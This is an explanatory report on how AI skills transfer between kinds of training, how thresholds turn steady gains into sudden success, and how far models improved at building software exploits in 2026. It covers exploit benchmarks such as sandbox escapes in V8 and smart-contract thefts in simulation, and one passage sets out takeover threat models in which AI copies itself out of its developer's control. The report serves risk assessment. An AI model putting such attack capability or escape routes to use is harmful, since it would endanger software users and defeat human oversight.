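The gains in math and coding from chat training came early, and the early effect on coding was large. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. With 5,000 prompts and four times as many rounds, those scores hardly changed, but the conversation score rose from 34.8% to 61.2%.

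The chat prompts covered many subjects, so some of the apparent transfer may be direct practice. The size of the gap in conversation also depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, chat training still beat mathematics training with a checker, but by 21.9% to 8.9%. All these tests ask for a single answer, not the long series of actions needed to repair or attack a large program.

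### Variety of tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on many kinds of task produces more general gains. They set aside 50 of their 400 automatic environments as a test with 2,500 problems. They trained four small models, of 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments. All four models did better on the test when trained on more environments. Because a single environment can generate endless problems, the models trained on only one lacked variety rather than data.

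The weighted sum doesn't predict this result, because spreading a fixed amount of effort over more randomly chosen tasks doesn't change the average weight on an unseen skill. The simplest correction is to assume diminishing returns. For example, again with invented numbers, progress on a task might grow with the square root of effort, and a tenth of that progress might carry over to an unseen skill. Sixteen units of effort on one task would then add 0.1 × √16 = 0.4 to the unseen skill, while one unit on each of 16 tasks would add 16 × 0.1 × √1 = 1.6.

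The exam environments came from the same collection as the training ones, so tests from elsewhere are more convincing. One small model trained on all 400 environments gained 3.37 points on outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Zeng and colleagues also trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model on either their environments or the collection of 103,000 mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. Training on the environments gave scores about two points higher on average. The scores were higher on coding and logic and about the same on the AIME competitions, even though the other collection was designed for mathematics. Many of the environments come from programming contests but ask the model to work out the answer by hand instead of writing a program. The improvement in writing code is therefore a real case of transfer, though all of these gains are only a few points,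 far from a capability jump.

### Work habits in larger models

Two experiments at Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, suggest that work habits transfer between long tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

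The trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at these repairs, up from 38%, and its repairs added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues think the office tasks taught it to keep track of requirements and check its work. But they did only one training run and didn't compare it with an equal amount of software training. The model had also begun by imitating 3,000 office-task attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of these habits from Kimi.

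Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, skipped the imitation stage and used a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. The gains ranged from 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 20 points on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take many hours. On SWE-Marathon, the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one.

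The original model had often come close to passing. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it built nearly everything on a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. The trained model passed all 137. On another task, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files, with no existing program to compare against. It first wrote a compressor to make its own test files, although the training set contained no compression tasks.

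Such habits would help with any long task that has a precise goal, including attacking software. But Mehta and colleagues trained and tested only on coding-assistant tasks, so their results don't measure how much this training improves exploit development.

### From coding to security

In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much training carries over between general computer work and security. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate 4,000 recorded attempts at tasks. One version learned from general command-line tasks, and another from repairs of known security flaws.

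| Training | Security repair (LiveCVEBench) | Security repair (PatchEval) | General command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| General tasks | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| Security repair | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

On both tests, general training improved security repair about half as much as security training did. The match with the 0.5 in the invented example is a coincidence. Security training improved general work slightly more than general training did. *SecureVibe* (2026) also reports that training a model to write secure code improved its ordinary software repairs.

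Habits probably explain much of this. The untrained model took about 16 steps per task and submitted its repairs without checking them, while the trained models took about 58 steps and ran tests. But a model trained on repairs may never practise the techniques an exploit needs for controlling memory and getting past defences.

Even within security, transfer is uneven. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find short strings hidden in a computer system by means such as unusual file attributes. Its success rate on skills kept out of training rose from 11.6% to 43.6%. Training also changed which of 100 outside security challenges the model solved. The largest gain, 33 points, was in forensics, which resembles the training tasks because it involves recovering hidden information.

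*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports exploit scores for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Coding made up 68% of the model's reinforcement learning tasks, and security made up 4%. Compared with its predecessor, the model's score rose from 19.0 to 71.9 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and from 16.6 to 47.9 on ExploitBench. Coding practice may have contributed to the rise in exploit skill, but Xiaomi changed several parts of the training at once. The model also had a lot of direct practice in security, with about 1,000 attempts at security tasks in every training step, by Xiaomi's figures.

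Xiaomi's comparison with other models also shows that coding skill doesn't determine exploit skill. Its smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE (67.9 versus 73.0) but much lower on ExploitBench (25.3 versus 78.5). Differences in size, pretraining or security training could explain the ExploitBench gap.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whatever its text contains, so a larger pretraining run tends to improve many skills together. In the weighted sum, this adds a term for every skill. If that term raises each rate of gain in the invented example by 3, exploits gain 7.2 and prose gains 4.0. Exploits then improve 1.8 times as fast as prose, down from 4.2 times.

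Experiments by Yin and colleagues show this contrast on a small scale. They repeated four runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has twice as many parameters as their smaller model and so needs more computation to pretrain on the same text. After identical chat training, the larger model scored about 2 to 8 points higher on seven of nine tests across mathematics, coding and conversation. Switching the smaller model's post-training from checked mathematics to chat raised its conversation score by 31 points and left its MATH-500 score almost unchanged.

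Pretraining may also set the transfer weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that almost any training improves mathematics because their model's pretraining data contained so much of it, and that logic puzzles needed their own training because they were rare in that data. They didn't test this by changing the pretraining data, but it fits the early gains from chat training, which look more like drawing out existing ability than teaching mathematics. If they are right, coding practice would improve a model's exploits most when its pretraining data included a great deal about software security.

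Some of what a model learns in pretraining applies much more narrowly. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all models did worse on security flaws published after the model's release, which they attribute to unfamiliar software. Qwen3-Coder took about 10 steps on average to make its first successful edit on newer flaws, compared with 6 on older ones.

### What small models can show

Small models let researchers change one thing at a time. Yin and colleagues could try many combinations of prompt and reward because each run on a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight graphics processors. By contrast, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Small experiments are good evidence that transfer exists, can be one-sided, and depends on the method and order of training.

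Experiments on small models are a poor guide to how much training in one skill improves others in leading models, and their estimates can be too high or too low. A lightly trained small model can still make easy improvements, such as formatting its answers properly or running tests before it submits a fix. These improvements help with almost every task, and a leading model has already made most of them, which inflates the estimates from small models.

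A small model may know too little about a difficult skill for transfer from other training to show in its scores. Xiaomi's previous model scored 0.2% on ExploitGym, a test of building working exploits. If coding practice had made that model somewhat better at the early steps of an attack, its score might still have been close to zero. So if coding practice doesn't raise a small model's exploit score, that is only weak evidence about whether it would help a model that already succeeds occasionally.

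None of these experiments measures how much ordinary coding practice improves exploit development in a leading model. A developer could measure it by training one copy on coding tasks that exclude security and another on exploits for the same length of time. At Xiaomi's prices, the two runs would cost about $5 million.

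## How steady improvement produces sudden success

A model can get better at every early stage of an attack and still score zero on a test that counts only complete attacks. If it keeps improving at the same pace, its score eventually rises above zero and can then climb quickly. Someone who sees only the score will conclude that the model changed suddenly, although it had been improving steadily.

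### Three meanings of "jump"

People use the word "jump" for three different things:

- A trend break: the skill itself improves much faster than before, or gains several years' worth of progress at once.
- A threshold crossing: the skill improves at its usual pace but reaches the level at which it becomes useful or dangerous.
- A measurement artefact: the skill improves steadily, but the test makes the improvement look abrupt because of how it awards points or how seldom anyone runs it.

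Computer chess has had all three. The gap between two chess players' or programs' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game between them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was very regular, with one notable exception in 2008, when the top rating gained an extra four years' worth of progress. Part of that gain was a measurement artefact, because the Swedish testers had moved some programs to faster computers. The rest was probably a trend break, since a new program, Deep Rybka 3, also produced large rises on two other lists that hadn't changed their hardware. The threshold crossing came during ordinary progress in 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

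Infrequent testing also makes steady improvement look sudden. If a program gains 50 points a year, someone who tests it once a decade will record a single rise of 500 points.

### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. If it then makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

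$$1 - (1 - p^{20})^n$$

| Reliability per step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.15% | 11% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 82% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a model's error rate per step starts at 40% and its developer halves it every year. On tasks that take 20 steps, the model would succeed on a single attempt 0.004% of the time in the first year, about 1% in the second, and 12%, 36% and 60% in the next three. Although the error rate fell by the same proportion each year, a customer would have found the product useless for two years and useful soon afterwards.

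Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete. For a success rate $s$, the number of steps is:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. These improvements would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

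### Retries need a checker

Retries lower the reliability a model needs to complete a task. For an even chance of completing the 20-step task in one attempt, a model needs 96.6% reliability per step. For an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, it needs only 78%. The imaginary developer who halves the error rate every year would reach 78% about 2.7 years before reaching 96.6%.

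Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Picking one of the 100 attempts at random brings the chance of success back to 1.15%. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But two common ways of choosing among the answers, taking the most frequent one and using a reward model, couldn't pick out the rare correct ones.

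The checker must also be accurate. If 1.15% of attempts succeed and the checker accepts 1% of the failures, 46% of the attempts it accepts will be failures. A program can check an exploit cheaply and accurately by running it, but testing an idea for AI research may take an expensive experiment.

The time a good checker saves depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for METR's data, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

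Under this rule, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth of its 50% time horizon. If time horizons double every seven months, models will reach 99% reliability on a given task about four years after they reach 50%. They will reach a 1% success rate about 19 months before they reach 50%. Somebody who can easily check the results and pay for hundreds of attempts could therefore use AI for a task about five years before somebody who needs it to work the first time.

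The wait for high reliability may be even longer than the rule predicts. Under the rule, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a sixth to a quarter.

### When steps and attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume that each step, and each attempt, has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Neither assumption holds exactly.

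Sinha and colleagues tested models on a very easy task with many steps. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, though reasoning models did not. In a separate test of how many steps a model could do in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

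Steps can also become harder because the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) ran four experiments in which two open reasoning models were asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task was longer. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists the models had to read.

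Other departures from the simple model help the AI. An AI that notices and repairs half its mistakes raises its reliability per step from 90% to 95%, which triples its success on the 20-step task. Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's chance of failure probably falls as it gets further into a task. Good recovery could explain such a fall, but Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that it happens. If some tasks are easy throughout and others hard throughout, the long tasks that an AI completes will mostly be easy ones, so the average failure rate will appear to fall with length even if it stays constant within every task.

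Such differences between tasks also make retries less useful, because a model that fails a task once will often keep failing it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's repeated runs of the same tasks. Zhao reports that all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Retries help less when success rates vary more across tasks, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 1.15% of attempts at every task. With 100 attempts per task, it will solve 69% of tasks. If half the tasks have a success rate of 2.2% and half have 0.1%, the average is still 1.15%, but the model will solve only 49%. If it always solves 1.15% of tasks and never solves the rest, retries add nothing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the intermediate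 pattern in real data. On any one problem, extra attempts quickly reduced the chance that every attempt would fail, but the average over all problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had tiny success rates.

Someone who needs only one success, on any task, can avoid this problem by trying 100 randomly chosen tasks once each. The chance of at least one success is then close to 69%, regardless of how difficulty varies across tasks. This roughly describes an attacker who will accept any of many possible targets, but not one who must break into a particular system.

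When tasks vary in difficulty, the average score also rises more gradually than in the table, because easy tasks cross the threshold before hard ones.

### From gradual progress to sudden danger

One argument from early 2026 is that steady progress could make AI dangerous with little warning. It was a response to critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who think gradual progress makes a sudden AI takeover unlikely. According to the argument, general ability rises gradually, but safety depends on whether a model can do particular things, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, designing a virus, manipulating people and doing AI research. Models could go from occasionally succeeding at each of these to reliably succeeding in a short time. Since all of these skills depend on general ability, they might also arrive close together, and one new model could add the last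 skill needed for a dangerous combination.

The argument relies on three examples: coding, horses and chess.

In February 2025, programmers found Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat useful. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 changed how many of them worked, although it seemed to be an ordinary improvement on earlier models. The suggested explanation is that early coding agents compounded their errors until their reliability passed a certain level. This fits the arithmetic of tasks with many steps, but the evidence is mostly users' impressions. A faster rate of improvement may also have contributed, because Epoch AI found that progress sped up when developers introduced reasoning models.

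The horse example comes from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Engines improved steadily for two centuries after 1700, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Replacement can therefore begin long after improvement does and then happen quickly. The example is weaker as an illustration of one technology crossing a threshold, because the cars and tractors that replaced horses mostly ran on petrol, not steam.

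Jones's chess example has numbers that we can check. He writes that chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. The standard Elo formula gives a program's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

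Here $d$ is the program's rating minus the human's. An expected score of 10% corresponds to a gap of −382 points and 90% to +382, so the program must gain about 763 points to go from one to the other. At 50 points a year, that takes some 15 years. In ten years it would gain 500 points and go from 10% to about 66%. Even with four extra years of progress, as in 2008, it would gain only about 700. Winning 90% of games is also harder than reaching an expected score of 90%, because draws don't count as wins.

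At that pace, the program's expected score rises gradually, by no more than about seven percentage points in any year. Programs took far longer to move through the whole range of human skill. According to AI Impacts, they entered that range by 1957 at the latest, so they needed about half a century to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the best.

Chess is a better example if success means winning a match instead of a single game. Suppose the two sides play a match of 25 games with no draws. A program that wins 40% of games has a 15% chance of winning the match, and one that wins 60% has an 85% chance. Moving from 40% to 60% takes only 141 rating points, or less than three years. The chance of winning the match rises much faster than the chance of winning a game because the match depends on many games, just as a long task depends on many steps.

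So the first part of the argument is sound. An outcome can change quickly while the skill behind it improves steadily. Whether the change takes months or decades depends on how fast the skill improves and how many steps must go right.

The claim that dangerous skills will arrive together is more doubtful. Skills improve at very different rates depending on what developers train, and if a takeover needs several skills, it won't be possible until the last one arrives. This gives people time to study the others. But the others may be very strong by then, and a developer could produce the last one quickly by training for it.

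In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind also expects general ability to rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow, but concludes that developers can usually prepare for dangerous abilities in advance. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI takes over much of the research. Google DeepMind accepts that sudden improvements will occur but thinks developers can cope if the jumps aren't too large, frequent or general. If only one narrow skill jumps, the model's other weaknesses will usually prevent it from completing real tasks. This is more reassuring about a takeover, which needs many skills, than about software exploits, where one strong skill can be enough if a human attacker uses it.

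### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had been debating a similar question since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, beat guessing after about eight times as much training computation as the largest GPT-3 model.

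Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also recognised a possible problem with the scoring. On six of the tasks, small models assigned more and more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, on this problem. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$. Its expected score is about $p^5$ on a test that requires an exact match, and $5(1-p)$ on a test that counts wrong digits. As $p$ rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the expected share of exact matches jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%.

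Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, the sudden improvements became smooth. They also used many more test questions, because a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 90% chance of getting no correct answers on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

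An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that, given the result, we could perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed".

Later work doesn't support such a general conclusion. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of 12 tests, including a broad examination called MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. Two of the four were examinations, and on these the turning point remained when Du and colleagues used scores that give partial credit.

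A flat average can hide changes in both directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six tests by difficulty. As models grew, they got better and then worse on the easy questions, but worse and then better on the hard ones. These trends roughly cancelled out until the overall score began to rise sharply.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs can also produce sudden changes. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition and tested them on longer sums than any in training. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method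 and one that hadn't, with few in between. The probability of learning the method rose gradually with model size. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

They saw the same split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to give valid answers to multiple-choice questions and others scored close to zero. If large models behave the same way, the timing of a jump is partly luck, because a developer usually trains only one model of a given size.

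Smooth measures can also hide sudden learning. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tracks the loss on individual examples instead of the average, and finds groups of examples that a model learns abruptly while the average falls smoothly. A model learns many small skills at different times, so the average doesn't show the separate jumps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes small networks that learn a type of arithmetic. They first memorise the training examples and fail on new ones. During this long plateau, a general method slowly forms inside the network, and accuracy on new problems rises sharply once that method replaces memorisation. The review concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which jumps reflect a real change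 inside the model.

Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use the word for sudden improvements and others for abilities that nobody trained. An ability can fit either definition without fitting the other.

Google DeepMind reviewed the published cases of sudden jumps in 2025 and found that most jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points. It found only a few in which a model went from guessing to more than 90%, and the two it describes followed increases in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, with the way the model is used held fixed. Google DeepMind warns that later training and better tools might produce larger jumps.

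Reinforcement learning can cause sudden jumps in a way that the early debate didn't consider. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore a model's answers without changing the model, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score is also the reward. A score without partial credit can therefore cause a real break in the trend, as it did on the Manufactoria puzzles.

### Why a smooth score doesn't remove the danger

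Suppose Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case. A smooth score would then help people predict what models will be able to do, but the harm could still arrive suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the relationship as:

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

Here $Z_s$ is a model's underlying score at scale $s$, $\tau$ is the score that a task requires, and $A_s$ is the chance of success. Even if $Z_s$ rises smoothly, $A_s$ can rise steeply as the score passes $\tau$. A tester can choose a different score but often can't change $\tau$. For example, a password with one wrong character doesn't work. ExploitBench shows progress by giving credit for each of 16 steps, but an attacker who needs to run code on someone's computer gains little from stopping one step short. Google DeepMind makes the same point about general abilities: "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric,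 not its linear cousin".

A smooth measure doesn't always reveal where the threshold is, either. Schaeffer and other researchers returned to the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). According to Google DeepMind's summary, one reason they found is that a model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on both how much probability it gives the right answer and how it divides the rest among the wrong answers.

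Some thresholds are sharper than those produced by a chain of steps. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, a single neutron produces about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.01, there are about 21,000 neutrons after 1,000 rounds, and the number keeps growing. AI that improves AI could behave this way, but only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. The comparison illustrates that possibility but is not evidence for it.

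Cost creates a more ordinary threshold. Suppose an attempt at a 20-step attack costs $50 and a successful attack earns $1,000. With 80% reliability per step, each success costs about $4,300, so an attacker who cares only about money won't bother. At 90%, each success costs about $410, and the attack is profitable. The break-even point is about 86%. Attackers differ in their costs and goals, so they wouldn't all start at the same time. But for any one of them, a small improvement in the model can turn an attack that isn't worth trying into one worth repeating against every available target.

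## How much AI improved at building software exploits

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. The model almost always failed to build an exploit without human help. A month later, Mythos Preview often succeeded. Estimates of the size of this jump vary by test, partly because the best models had already reached the top of the scale on most tests that existed in April.

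### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's simplest comparison measured how often two models could exploit flaws in the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had since fixed them in version 148. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a large part of the way to a working exploit.

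These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws, so Mythos Preview may have exploited a few flaws many times. The exploits also worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine by itself, and an attacker would need more than that to take over a whole browser. But both limits applied to Opus 4.6 as well.

Another of Anthropic's tests covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them. It uses about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker controls what the program does next.

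| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mild crashes slightly more than doubled, while full hijacks went from none to ten. Ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a success rate of about one in 700, which is too low for an attack on one particular program but enough for an attacker who would accept any of the thousand programs. All ten targets had the latest security fixes.

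Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This anecdote doesn't establish a success rate, and the model failed at some exploits. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but couldn't turn the flaw into a working attack.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the crash test because the company keeps it private. Cheng and colleagues report that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. By late May there were two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

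### Where models stop on ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws that Google has since fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a copy of V8 that still has it, along with the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit.

The model is graded on 16 steps, starting with reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. It then has to read and change memory inside the V8 sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's objects, and escape the sandbox. The last step is running arbitrary code in the V8 process, which in a browser roughly amounts to controlling one tab.

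For the early steps, the automatic checker runs the model's code on the flawed and patched versions and compares the results. For the later steps, V8 issues a challenge that only a successful exploit can answer, and the checker repeats this with a different memory layout each time. An exploit that worked once because the model had hard-coded a memory address would then fail.

Cheng and colleagues found that models got stuck at two points. Every model they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but models older than Opus 4.6 made no progress inside the sandbox. Opus 4.6 and some later models made progress there but got stuck at its boundary. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, and it did so for more than half of the flaws. It reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in the same set-up reached it on any. One other model on the public scoreboard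 had reached the last step on two flaws, with the help of its developer's private software.

Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws at least once in six tries. Three tries used the basic version of the test, and three used a version that reminded the model how many turns it had left and encouraged it to keep going. Its success rate on a single try was therefore lower than 21 in 41, but 21 in 41 is the relevant figure for an attacker who can test exploits in private first.

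Lee also examined some of the exploits by hand. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, whereas Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee had once discussed with the developer of a known exploit, and that they had dismissed as too complex. There was no public information on the technique, so the model can't simply have reproduced it from its training data.

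### ExploitGym and smart contracts

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built it from 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and ordinary programs. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that reads a secret string it shouldn't be able to reach. The standard version turns off several of the target's defences, which makes it easier than ExploitBench in that respect.

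| Model | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 |

Models sometimes got the secret by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one, so another AI model checks for such cases. The increase is tenfold without those cases and about sixfold with them. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the sixfold figure is arguably closer to the practical change.

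Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or about 17%. The highest possible score is below 100%, because some of the flaws can't be used to run code. The benchmark's developers estimated that 60% to 70% can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded with roughly a quarter of the flaws that could be used to run code.

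Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They gave each model eight tries at 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, after every tested model's training data ended, so no model could have read about the attacks in training. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. Much of the money came from contracts that only one or two models could exploit, so the totals make Mythos Preview's lead look more general than it is.

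### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one measures defence. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and estimated when the line would reach each new model's score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, which would have reached its score around November 2026.

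The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump could have been modest or large. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another model from the spring of 2026, was about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but neither includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend.

The measured size of the jump depends heavily on the tests where scores still had room to rise. Epoch AI attributes a lot of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart contracts and a set of simulated networks. On older tests such as Cybench and CyberGym, the model was at or near the maximum score. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some benchmarks. It chose 95% for CyberGym, because about one description in 20 was too vague, and 65% for ExploitGym, where any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. Some of the tests count only a model's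 first attempt, while OpenAI's simulated networks count a success in any of 16 attempts.

### Two versions of the same model

Many people thought at the time that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave some evidence for this. AISI gives models capture-the-flag challenges, in which they break into a small target system to find a hidden string. On the hardest challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, gentic.news reported. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview had put its score at 73%, still within two points of GPT-5.5.

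But testers were using two versions of Mythos Preview. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and some outside tests, including AISI's first ones, used an early checkpoint. Anthropic gave a later and much stronger version to the organisations in Project Glasswing. In Epoch AI's index, the early version is very close to GPT-5.5, and the later one is well ahead. So the sceptics were right about the early version, which was the one in their comparisons.

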